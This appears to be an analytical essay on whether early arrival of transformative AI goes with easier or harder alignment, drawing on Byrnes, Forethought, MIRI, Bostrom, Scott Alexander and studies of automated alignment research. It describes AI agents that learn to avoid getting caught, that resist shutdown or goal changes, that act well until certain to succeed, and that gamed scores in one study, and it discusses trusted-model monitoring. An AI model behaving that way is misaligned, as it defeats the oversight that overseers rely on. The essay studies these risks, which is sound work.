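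If the rule does hold, a language model's kind behaviour is fairly good evidence that it will keep behaving kindly. People who behave well in ordinary text are seldom preparing a betrayal, and the same is true of a model that copies them. Byrnes therefore accepts that the good behaviour of models like Claude is a reason to feel better about those models.

A brain-like AI would have no such inheritance, because it would treat human behaviour as information. Byrnes gives the example of a man called Ahmed who stands in a queue and leaves with ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that queueing leads to ice cream, and something about what Ahmed wants, but gains no desire to fit in or to see Ahmed happy. The AI's desires would have to come from a reward function that programmers write in code. Earlier reinforcement learning systems showed that an agent can satisfy such code literally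 without doing what its programmers intended. One program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. Byrnes expects this type of failure to become a serious problem again, although many researchers now treat it as almost a joke because language models interpret requests roughly as a person would.

Developers could try to solve this by showing people many examples of AI behaviour, training a classifier on their judgments, and using its outputs as the reward. Language models are already trained on human feedback in much this way. Byrnes thinks this works only because the training is mild, with developers penalising the model for drifting too far from what it learned in pretraining. A brain-like system would have to learn every ability from scratch through reward, which takes far stronger optimisation. The classifier cannot fully distinguish an agent that avoids doing bad things from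 one that avoids getting caught, and he argues that the agent would end up trying to avoid getting caught.

Brain-like AI would also keep learning after release, as people do. An agent with good intentions in January might form new concepts by June and think of options that nobody considered when testing it. This undermines plans to have weaker, trusted AI supervise stronger AI. If the stronger system has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company, a supervisor can't judge a random 0.1% of its decisions without learning most of what it has learned. A supervisor that learned all that would go through the same changes, so people would have less reason to trust it.

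This theory is about a machine that nobody has built, but it has one natural test case in the human brain, which does produce people who care about each other. Byrnes suspects that the genome achieves this with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code in the brain's reward function. Identifying those lines is one of his research aims, so he regards the problem as unsolved but not hopeless.

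However, he offers only limited support for the view that early arrival is a good sign. In 2023 he wrote that he would be only "slightly less concerned" about AI if he thought language models were sufficient. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) explains why. He argues that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know, so superintelligence will need to be able to search for whatever achieves a goal. Either a new paradigm will provide this ability, or somebody will modify language models until they have it, weakening the influence of human text in the process. He expects the result to be ruthless by default in both cases.

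A commenter replied that a language model might keep humanlike goals as it gets better at pursuing them, because it would be building on imitation of people who have such goals. The size of the link depends heavily on who is right. If the commenter is right, the two routes differ greatly in difficulty, but if Byrnes is right, they differ mainly in the period before superintelligence, when AI could already be transformative. Even that difference would matter to Leike, who plans to align a system about as good as people at alignment research and have it help with the rest. Whether language models stay easy to align as they grow more capable is an empirical question that evidence from the models of 2022 cannot settle.

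### An example with two routes

A small model with invented numbers shows how the route to transformative AI can link its arrival date to alignment difficulty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that scaling language models is enough for transformative AI. If it is enough, AI arrives early with probability 0.8 and alignment is easy with probability 0.6. If a new paradigm is needed, both probabilities are 0.2. Suppose also that the date and the difficulty are independent within each route.

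Of 100 such worlds, scaling is enough in 50, and AI arrives early in 40 of those and late in 10. The other 50 need a new paradigm, and AI arrives early in 10 of those and late in 40. Alignment is easy in 26 of the 50 early worlds, or 52% (24 where scaling was enough and 2 that needed a new paradigm). It is easy in 14 of the 50 late worlds, or 28% (6 and 8, respectively). A forecaster who gave easy alignment a 40% chance and then learned only that AI was coming early should raise that to 52%.

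The chance of success also depends on the time available. Suppose that if alignment is easy, the chance is 0.9 when AI arrives early and 0.95 when it arrives late. If alignment is hard, suppose the chance is 0.1 when AI arrives early and 0.4 when it arrives late.

| | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 52% | 28% |
| Success | 52% | 55% |
| Success if date and difficulty were independent | 42% | 62% |
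| Success if scaling is enough | 58% | 73% |
| Success if it takes a new paradigm | 26% | 51% |

The link cuts the advantage of late arrival from 20 percentage points to about 4. If language models were somewhat easier to align, early arrival would have the advantage instead. With a 70% chance of easy alignment on the scaling route, rather than 60%, the chance of success would be 58% for early arrival and just under 57% for late. This corresponds to a slope b above 1 in the lognormal model, where difficulty falls faster than the time available.

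Averaged over both dates, the chance of success is 53.5% with the link and 52% without it. The link raises the overall chance here, whereas a positive correlation lowered it in the lognormal example. Easy alignment adds 80 percentage points to the chance of success if AI arrives early but only 55 if it arrives late, so concentrating the easy cases among early arrivals helps.

The gap between 52% and 28% is the product of two differences. Easy alignment is 40 percentage points more likely on the scaling route than on the other, and the scaling route is 60 points more likely in early worlds than in late ones, so the gap is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 points. Someone who shares Byrnes's pessimism might put easy alignment at 15% on the scaling route and 10% on the other. Its probability would then be 14% given early arrival and 11% given late arrival, leaving hardly any link. Someone who instead thinks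 a new paradigm could come quickly might lower the chance of early arrival to 60% on the scaling route and raise it to 40% on the other, which would make the probabilities of easy alignment 44% and 36%.

The link also mostly disappears for forecasters who are sure of the route to transformative AI. A forecaster who is 95% confident that scaling is enough would expect alignment to be easy in 59% of early worlds and 53% of late ones. The argument is therefore strongest for people who are undecided about whether scaling language models is enough, and it should weaken as evidence on that question comes in, whichever answer the evidence supports.

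### Learning that AI is near and making it arrive sooner

The success figures for early and late arrival, 52% and 55%, compare different worlds, most of which reached transformative AI by different routes. The effect of a delay is the difference it makes within the same world, so the small gap between the figures doesn't show that delaying AI would achieve very little.

In a world where scaling is enough and AI would arrive early, the chance of success is 58%. If a government or a group of companies delays AI and it is still built from language models, the chance rises to 73%, because alignment is just as hard but researchers have longer to work on it. If the delay lasts so long that a new paradigm overtakes language models, the chance falls to 51%. On these numbers, the delay is worthwhile unless it has more than about a two-thirds chance of leading to a new paradigm.

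A forecaster who knows only that AI is on course to arrive early, and not by which route, should estimate 52% without a delay and 69% with a delay that doesn't change the route. The 69% is far above the 55% for worlds where AI would have arrived late anyway, because in most of those worlds people had to wait for the harder kind of AI.

Funding a crash programme because alignment is easier in worlds where transformative AI arrives early would be the same mistake in reverse. If the money speeds up whichever route was going to work, a world that was heading for late arrival drops from a 55% chance of success to 32%. Early arrival caused by extra funding is not evidence that language models were enough.

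How a delay affects the route depends on what it slows down. Byrnes thought a pause on training unusually large models would probably be good if transformative AI is going to look like a language model, and would probably do harm if it is going to look very different. He guesses that scaling and work on new algorithms compete, so restricting one speeds up the other. In the two-route example, such a pause in a world already waiting for a new paradigm could turn a late arrival into an early one and cut the chance of success from 51% to 26%. In a world where scaling is enough, it might give a rival design time to catch up, much as in Adam Jermyn's thought experiment about losing the ability to make chips. Byrnes would rather researchers stopped publishing the algorithmic ideas that transformative AI needs, although he doubts that asking them to would gain much time.

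*How hard a problem is alignment?* is more hopeful about a change of route. It predicts that if language models prove insufficient, AI progress will slow down before or during the switch to a new architecture, giving alignment researchers some unexpected extra time. In the example, this slowdown makes late arrival more likely on the new route. It also strengthens the link between date and difficulty, because the harder kind of AI would then rarely arrive early.

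None of this justifies racing ahead with language models to forestall something worse. Spending more on scaling won't produce transformative AI if scaling isn't enough. If it is enough, moving arrival from late to early lowers the chance of success from 73% to 58%. A race would make sense only if a paradigm that is harder to align were about to produce transformative AI and language models could still do so first.

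### Easier alignment can still come too late

*How hard a problem is alignment?* is the clearest example of a paper that accepts the argument from language models but still expects alignment not to be solved in time. It calls language models a pretty good kind of AI to align, and its author's estimate of the danger has fallen in the last five years, partly for that reason. Yet it estimates that even if the field grew by 50% a year instead of the present 20%, only 40% to 80% of the work would be done in five years. The author thinks things might turn out well with ten years available, much faster growth and a problem closer in size to steam engine safety than to the Apollo programme, but considers the outlook much worse with two years and no pause.

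Millidge's optimism also depends on how much time is available. A problem that ordinary research will probably solve within ten years is fairly straightforward by the field's standards, but it will still be unsolved if transformative AI arrives after four. Leike said in January 2026 that he had never been more optimistic about alignment, but he warned in the same article that AI was beginning to automate its own development, which might leave little time to learn how to align a superintelligence.

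Forethought counts the safety of the current paradigm as a reason to expect a lower risk of AI takeover if transformative AI arrives soon. But it judges that the overall risk is probably lower on longer timelines, because more people and money will have gone into preventing takeover and takeoff is likely to be slower. These judgments are consistent because the first is about alignment's intrinsic difficulty and the second is about its difficulty in practice.

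The two-route example obscures this problem because its most generous assumption is that easy alignment work nearly always finishes in time, giving a 0.9 chance of success when alignment is easy and AI arrives early. If the work finished in time in only 60% of such worlds, the chance of success would be 36% given early arrival, compared with 55% given late arrival, even though alignment would still be nearly twice as likely to be easy in the early worlds.

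## The view that early arrival makes alignment harder

An early arrival date could hurt alignment by leaving too little time to train researchers, accumulate knowledge and prepare governments. It could also change the problem itself, if developers in a hurry build AI that is harder to understand and skimp on safety work. Both are reasons to worry about an early date, but only the effects of haste would make the dependence between alignment difficulty and arrival date negative.

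### What fewer years take away

Alignment research builds on itself, because researchers train newcomers and use past results to decide what to study next. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. Extra money can't easily make up for lost time. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought doubts that safety projects could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars, because organisations and researchers take time to get going. Arrival in 2035 or 2045 rather than 2027 would also allow 8 or 18 more years of progress in mathematics, cybersecurity and other fields that alignment draws on.

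Early arrival also leaves governments less time to respond. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that societies already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and that faster AI progress need not make them any quicker. Rushed officials might adopt restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. But rapid progress might also spur them to act, and AI might help them forecast what is coming. It is also hard to know how much time to plan for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked forecasters whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. They gave this an 18% chance if AI systems come to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

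None of this lengthens D, the time needed. If the field grows on the same schedule regardless of when AI arrives, it solves alignment in the same year either way. The lognormal model already includes this loss under independence, so a forecaster who also made the correlation negative because researchers will have done less by an early date would count the missing years twice.

### Forethought's scenarios for 2027, 2035 and 2045

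Forethought's rough research note of January 2026 describes how prepared the world might be if AI research were fully automated at each of three dates. In the 2027 scenario, governments and most industries outside software have adopted little AI. The US government has made no major investment in AI safety research, and no binding international agreement on transformative AI exists. People also have little time to use human-level AI for safety work before superintelligence arrives.

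By 2035, AI at today's level or better will have had a decade to spread through the economy, and governments and companies will have got used to it. The United States will probably still lead in AI, though China may have overtaken it. By 2045, the two countries will be about equally likely to lead, and today's safety community will have had nearly twenty more years to raise money and work out a strategy. The community may also be able to use a large supply of human-level AI labour while AI is rapidly improving itself.

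Forethought finds it "quite likely" that takeover risk is lower on longer timelines, even allowing for the possibility that language models are safe. Apart from differences in preparation, it expects takeoff to be slower on longer timelines. A slower takeoff would help because the most workable defences use weaker, trusted models to train, monitor and restrain stronger ones, and these defences are less effective if the stronger models improve too quickly.

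Forethought's verdict is a judgment, and the note doesn't quantify it. The note does estimate that a future that avoids takeover is worth about 30–50% more if the automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. But this estimate depends on things like war and the concentration of power, so it is not evidence about alignment. The note also mentions a disadvantage of waiting that is relevant to takeover risk. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading companies, and they would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one. A later safety community might know much more about alignment and still have trouble getting developers to apply that knowledge.

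### How haste could change the problem

Early arrival goes with greater intrinsic difficulty only if haste changes the AI that people need to align. Suppose two designs could reach the same level of ability. One leaves a readable record of its reasoning, while the other is opaque but cheaper and faster to train. A developer with years to spare might wait for the readable design to catch up, but a developer with a rival three months behind would probably use the opaque one. Transformative AI would then arrive in a form that takes more work to align.

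This argument applies only if developers pass over a system that would have been easier to understand. If five more years of interpretability research would have explained the same model, the problem is again lost time.

Haste can also affect what developers know about their own systems. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who hand their work to AI may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Automated researchers also produce more code, experiments and decisions than people can review, and time pressure makes people careless. But according to the same paper, automated researchers leave logs and other traces that make their work easier to audit than human work, and they could help build better oversight tools. So automation might leave developers understanding their systems either better or worse.

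Competition could push developers to neglect alignment. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that a race favours unaligned AI because building it requires solving only one problem, while building aligned AI requires solving two. He compares this to nuclear fusion, where a bomb was built in the 1950s but there is still no power station.

Safety work would be a small part of a leading lab's effort even without further cuts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that a lab at full speed puts half its computing power into making AI more capable and 5% into safety during an 18-month takeoff. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same shares, with the other 45% serving customers. In its model, safety knowledge reduces every later hazard, so knowledge gained early protects more than the same knowledge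 gained later, and a lab that puts off safety work during a race can't fully make up for it afterwards.

In the second model, however, a lab can also take computing power for safety from its customers and keep capability research on schedule. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% would then cut customers' computing power by a ninth. A race to build the most capable system therefore doesn't have to reduce safety work, although a race for customers might.

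Cutting safety work raises intrinsic difficulty only if it leaves flaws in the system, for instance when nobody checks a training task and the model learns to cheat at it. Otherwise, the same amount of work takes more years. That still lengthens D, so it still counts as negative dependence under the measure used in the calculations.

The link may also come from a common cause, since fierce competition can both bring AI forward and weaken safety work. An early date would then be a bad sign, but a chip shortage that delayed every lab by three years would leave them competing just as fiercely. AI might also come early for a different reason, such as a breakthrough that puts one developer far ahead, and that developer could take more time over safety.

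### How safety might improve over time

McAleese made an early attempt to estimate how much an extra year of alignment research reduces the risk from superintelligence. He first estimated the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe. With no alignment work, he thought the risk might be 90% or more. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk for the century at about 10%, but that figure assumed a serious effort to reduce it. McAleese settled on 50% and guessed that each year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take roughly 50 years. On these figures, the risk is 45% if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and 31% if it arrives in 2041.

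The model treats alignment difficulty and arrival date as independent. It gives a 50% chance that what was known in 2022 was already enough for alignment, and each further year adds one percentage point to that chance, whether superintelligence is 5 years away or 45. Early arrival is more dangerous in the model only because it leaves less time, so the model can't be used to test whether early arrival also makes alignment itself harder.

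McAleese expects diminishing returns to slow progress on alignment and a growing number of researchers to speed it up, partly because a solution will seem more urgent as superintelligence gets closer. He also expects research to become more relevant near the end, when researchers can be surer which techniques the first superintelligence will use. He guesses that these effects together make progress roughly linear over time.

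But urgency and relevance depend on how far away superintelligence is, which conflicts with using one line for all dates. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of the last five years before arrival removes three points of risk and every earlier year removes one. The risk is then 35% for arrival in 5 years, compared with 45% on the straight line, and 10% for arrival in 30 years, compared with 20%. Beyond five years, each year of delay still lowers the risk by only one point. But a year of research done now removes three times as much risk if superintelligence is 5 years away as it does if superintelligence is 30 years away.

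In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI arrives. Before then, progress is moderate because researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help them, which gives them what Bostrom calls a "safety windfall". In his model, progress is very rapid for weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year. It then returns to roughly its pre-AGI pace for several years, because researchers have solved the easier problems, and eventually becomes very slow.

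If this is right, part of the alignment work can't happen until transformative AI exists. That part moves with the arrival date, which makes the dependence more positive. Suppose a one-year pause with the finished system is worth five ordinary years of research. A world that gets AI in 4 years and then pauses for one year would know as much about alignment as a world that had worked for 9 years without the system. In some of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI faster and then pause before deploying it. His recommended dates depend on the rates of progress he assumes and on counting only the interests of people now alive, but the idea of a windfall doesn't depend on whose interests are counted.

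A company with a rival a few weeks behind might deploy its system during the months when safety research would have been most productive, and so gain little from that windfall. Bostrom warns that a poorly designed pause could push the work toward less scrupulous developers or into secret programmes. The argument from competition therefore suggests that early arrival would do most harm if it came before governments could enforce a pause, and Forethought expects them to have no binding agreement in 2027.

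### AI that speeds up both kinds of research

The main reply to the worry about lost time is that AI may arrive early because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to its own systems, which speeds up the work. If the same systems speed up alignment research, D shrinks along with T. Automated research would then cause both early arrival and shorter alignment work, making the dependence between T and D positive.

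Suppose that at today's pace of research, transformative AI is 8 years away and alignment is 16. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, they take 2 years and 4 years. Alignment still takes twice as long, so an equal speed-up does not put it ahead. In the lognormal model, this corresponds to a slope b of 1, where the chance of success is the same for every arrival date. But alignment would be 2 years late instead of 8, so a much shorter pause could make up the difference. Scientific American quotes Anthropic as wanting the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development so that alignment research can keep up.

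If alignment research only doubles in speed while capability research quadruples, alignment takes 8 years and AI arrives in 2. Alignment is now much less likely to be ready in time, but the time it needs has halved, so alignment time and arrival time are positively dependent, with a slope of 0.5. Even if AI helps alignment research less than it helps capability research, then, early arrival worsens the shortage of time without making the problem itself harder.

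AI is already good at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, which is an important part of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models' ability to do this on eight open-ended problems in AI research, including modelling human preferences and protecting models against hostile prompts. The model under test chose the experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same in every case, ran them. The models were compared with 24 human experts who worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each problem was the standard.

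Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, and was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was clearly more efficient, but how much more is uncertain. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before. The quality of their final results showed no such acceleration.

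The same evidence suggests that there is less time available. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since their tasks ran on a single chip and could be scored quickly and clearly.

Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme tried automating alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, which resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves. Scores ran from 0, if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, to 1, if it did as well as it would have after learning from correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel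 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents' best idea also worked on mathematics and coding problems, although a second idea worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on a larger model with Anthropic's own production training system, the improvement was not statistically significant. They suspect they applied it badly, and they tried only one way of getting the signal it needed from the model. The agents also looked for ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, for example, they found that the most common answer was often the correct one.

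In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* covered a wider range of problems. Their agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and cheating at tasks. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced safety researchers had offered ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), adds that the improvements may not last through extensive further training on other tasks.

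### Whether alignment research speeds up as much

All these successes came on problems where a computer could score the answer. Capability research has many such problems, because a developer can train a model, run a benchmark and try again. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research has fewer. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm to see whether it does. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much that evidence is worth.

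They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. If ten independent tests each had a 10% chance of missing a dangerous goal, the chance that all ten missed it would be one in ten billion, but it could be as high as 10% if they all relied on the same mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues think automated research will make such errors harder to find, because the agents share training data and ways of thinking, and because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice.

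AI does seem weaker at this kind of judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. Opus 5 performed close to chance, although it had roughly matched the human experts on four of the TasteVal problems. The two tests aren't exactly comparable, because TASTE measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which proposal would work, while TasteVal measures results.

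Unclear goals slow capability research as well. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports early evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research on their own. If the search for a new paradigm depends on such research, capability research also has a bottleneck.

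The effect of AI assistance depends on whether alignment or capability research has the larger share of work that AI can't speed up. Suppose that a quarter of alignment work, or 4 of the 16 years, depends on slow human judgment, and that AI does the rest four times as fast. Alignment then takes 7 years. If AI can speed up all of capability research, transformative AI arrives in 2 years and alignment needs 3.5 times the time available. But if AI can't speed up a quarter of capability research either, perhaps because of slow training runs or a shortage of chips, transformative AI arrives in 3.5 years and alignment again needs twice the time available.

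Nobody has good figures for these shares. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, but they treat this as an open question. They found little data on whether AI raises safety teams' productivity as much as other teams', and they recommend that companies start tracking the difference with staff surveys and tests on both kinds of research.

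Even good productivity figures could mislead if AI-run research contains unnoticed errors. Suppose a safety team finishes its planned work in 4 years instead of 16, but its tests share a flaw that would take another 6 years to find and correct. The company would then believe the work takes 4 years when it really takes 10. Bowkis and colleagues worry that such a company would deploy a dangerous system in good faith, because the first clear sign of an error in alignment research might be the catastrophe it causes.

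## The view that difficulty does not depend on the date

Someone can accept that an early date leaves fewer years for research and still think alignment takes the same amount of work whenever transformative AI arrives. This view can rest on any of three grounds. The hard part of alignment may be common to every very capable AI. The date may reveal little about which kind of AI comes first. Or links between date and difficulty may run in opposite directions and roughly cancel, so that zero correlation is a fair default while the true correlation is unknown.

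### If every very capable AI is equally hard to align

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), are the best-known defenders of the view that alignment is hard however AI is built. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that it is unclear whether language models can reach superintelligence, and that other approaches may get there soon if language models don't. They discuss language models because that approach is working now, but their warning is about superintelligence in general.

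*The Problem*, an introduction from MIRI, the research institute where both work, gives the reasoning that is supposed to hold for any method. To complete a long task in an unpredictable world, a system has to foresee obstacles and keep pursuing its goal when a plan fails. The chess program Stockfish already does this on a board, where it keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does. A system that did this in the real world would tend to resist anyone who got in its way, tried to change its goal or tried to switch it off, because each of these would make the goal less likely to be achieved. Many of the problems also appear only once a system is capable enough for a failure to be dangerous, so developers would have to solve them on the first critical try.

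That reasoning does not depend on language models or on a date. If it describes most alignment work, alignment takes about the same time under every paradigm. A forecaster could then be very unsure whether alignment takes ten years or fifty, and learning the arrival date would not reduce that uncertainty.

But other parts of MIRI's case do depend on how AI is built. MIRI expects superintelligence to have the wrong goals partly because developers train today's systems instead of designing them, and partly because this training is bad at instilling particular goals. It also thinks the companies aren't taking the problem seriously. All of this could change by 2050. MIRI expects that safer ways to build AI exist in principle, though it calls them a long-term hope. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky similarly limited his claims to the current path and "any other pathway we can easily jump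 to".

So the claim of constant difficulty applies to the kinds of AI that people might build in the next couple of decades. That is most of the range that matters to MIRI's researchers, since they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still twenty years away. A forecaster who puts a lot of probability on the 2050s can't rely on the claim in the same way. If a later method let developers choose a system's goals directly, late AI would be easier to align, and the dependence between difficulty and arrival date would be negative.

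The book's best-known analogy has the same limitation. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people use contraception, so training may also produce goals other than the intended ones. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* objects that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. Both arguments are about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, and their conclusions may not apply to other training methods.

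Constant difficulty also requires that language models gain no lasting advantage in alignment from learning on human text. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that advantage in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they distinguish the machinery needed to be one person from the machinery needed to predict many. *How hard a problem is alignment?* accepts the advantage, but the reassurance it provides would not automatically extend to whatever replaced language models.

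Optimists can also conclude that difficulty does not depend on the date. Some people believe in alignment by default, the idea that any training good enough to produce a useful system will also give it goals close enough to human values. Alignment would then be easy in both 2028 and 2048. Confidence that alignment is easy, or that it is hard, limits how much the chance of easy alignment can differ between early and late arrival. If a forecaster gives easy alignment a 5% chance overall, and early and late arrival are equally likely, the chance can't be above 10% for either. The ratio between the two could still be large, say 8% against 2%, which would matter to someone choosing whether to plan for early or late arrival.

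People with less extreme views also have reason to expect similar difficulty across paradigms, because much of today's alignment research would carry over. Researchers can run behavioural tests on any AI that can take them. Interpretability methods that look for the few components of a network active at a given moment may work on other designs. But methods that rely on reading a model's written reasoning would fail if the new system didn't write any, and a personality test that catches flattery in a language model might predict nothing about its successor. Suppose alignment takes 16 years of work for either kind of AI, and a new paradigm takes over after 10. The total rises to 19 years if results from 7 of those 10 years carry over, and to 26 if none do.

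Commercial pressure might also keep the difficulty from changing much. A system that nobody can steer makes a poor product, so companies have a reason to choose manageable successors to language models. But this pressure only selects against problems that customers and developers can see, so it would not rule out a system like Planner, the imaginary factory scheduler that behaves well until it is certain to succeed.

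Even if alignment were equally difficult in every AI paradigm, other factors would still link its difficulty to the arrival date, such as delays when alignment proves hard and AI that speeds up both alignment and capabilities research.

### Whether the date reveals the kind of AI

Some kinds of AI could be much harder to align than others without difficulty depending on the date, if each kind were about as likely to arrive early as late. The best argument for this is in Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander was answering people who think AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm, and he doesn't discuss alignment difficulty. But if a new paradigm could arrive as soon as a sufficiently scaled-up language model, an early date would be weak evidence about which of the two had arrived.

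Alexander treats AI methods as a family tree and asks how far back the common ancestor of AGI and language models will lie. His landmarks include the multilayer neural network in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer, the network design behind language models, in 2017. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning. Building it would take an advance about as large as the transformer. Another critic, Gary Marcus, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, which might take an advance as large as deep learning itself.

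Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he recommends it for conditions of true ignorance. He introduces it with the example of a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about it shouldn't expect to see it erupt that afternoon.

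The numbers follow if today is equally likely to be any point in the interval between two advances. When the last advance came t years ago, the chance that the next comes within x years is

x / (t + x)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so there is a 50% chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Deep learning was sixteen years old, so there is a 25% chance of an advance as large as that within a little over five years. The formula also leaves a 23% chance that no advance as large as the transformer comes in the next thirty years.

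One objection is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Alexander replies that fields also attract more researchers over time, which tends to keep advances evenly spaced, and that AI will soon add to their number. He therefore thinks the wait is probably shorter than Lindy's law implies. The advances on his own list are not very evenly spaced, though. Modern deep learning came 43 years after the multilayer network, and the transformer only 7 years after that. In 1983, Lindy's law would have given a 50% chance of the next landmark by 1999.

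A new idea also takes time to become a powerful system. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander says that most of that time was spent scaling up and that the computing power now exists. A commenter on Byrnes's *Foom and Doom 1* was less sure, and expected a new paradigm to begin in a weaker form, perhaps combined with language models, and to take a reasonable amount of time to pass through the range of human ability.

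Lindy's law is also a poor guide for anyone who has better information. It assumes that durations follow one particular heavy-tailed distribution, and nobody has shown that the gaps between AI paradigms do. Better information might include the money going into alternatives, which the news site Transformer covers in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. One complaint about language models is that they stop learning from experience because developers freeze them after training. One reader of Astral Codex Ten called continual learning the main bottleneck, while another suspected that the obstacle was mostly practicality and cost. If the second reader is right, the missing advance might be a modification of language models that leaves much of their alignment intact.

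Even if Alexander's estimate is right, the date still tells us something about difficulty. He compares the time by which a new paradigm has a 25% chance of arriving with the time that believers in language models expect AGI to take, by which their chance of AGI is closer to 50%. In the earlier example with two equally likely routes, alignment had a 60% chance of being easy if scaling was enough and a 20% chance if it took a new paradigm. Suppose scaling, if it is enough, has a 50% chance of producing transformative AI within four years. By Alexander's formula, the other route has a 31% chance of doing so if it needs an advance like the transformer, or 20% if it needs one like deep learning. Easy alignment is then 8 or 13 percentage points more likely if AI arrives within four years than if it arrives later, compared with 24 points in the original example. The link is much weaker, but still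 well above zero. A two-year lag between invention and use would raise the 8 points to 14.

Alexander's other argument counts partly against independence. He thinks leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, before progress resumes at the old rate. A change of paradigm would then hardly affect the date. But if companies switch only after a stall, transformative AI that arrived without one would almost certainly be a language model. And because money and training data can't keep growing at the recent pace, a failure to automate AI research by the early 2030s would be strong evidence that language models aren't enough.

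The earliest transformative AI could also be the most unusual in design. *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, a reply to John Wentworth's 2022 post, estimated that mainstream methods would take about ten years, give or take five. It also gave a 5% chance that an unusual design would set off an explosive takeoff within five years, and perhaps 10% in the five years after that. One such design would copy the brain's learning methods but leave out the parts responsible for compassion. On those figures, AI that arrived within five years would quite likely be the unfamiliar and more dangerous kind, so there would be a negative dependence between difficulty and arrival date.

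### Zero as a default

Most calculations, like the one in *Safety timelines*, assume independence for convenience. A better defence of the assumption is that there are plausible links in both directions. If small experiments teach researchers little about large systems, capability and alignment research will both be slow, so late arrival will go with hard alignment. If intelligence has a simple core, that would suggest instead that early arrival goes with hard alignment.

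A single fact can even be a reason for both optimism and pessimism. One commenter on *Safety timelines* imagined learning that developers had trained AGI by debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. It would be good news that they had used an alignment technique at all, but bad news that they had found nothing better, probably because timelines were short.

Zero can be the correct figure for someone who can't tell whether the link is positive or negative. The first row of the table comes from the two-route example, and the last row reverses the link in that example.

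| | Early and easy | Early and hard | Late and easy | Late and hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive link | 26% | 24% | 14% | 36% |
| No link | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Negative link | 14% | 36% | 26% | 24% |

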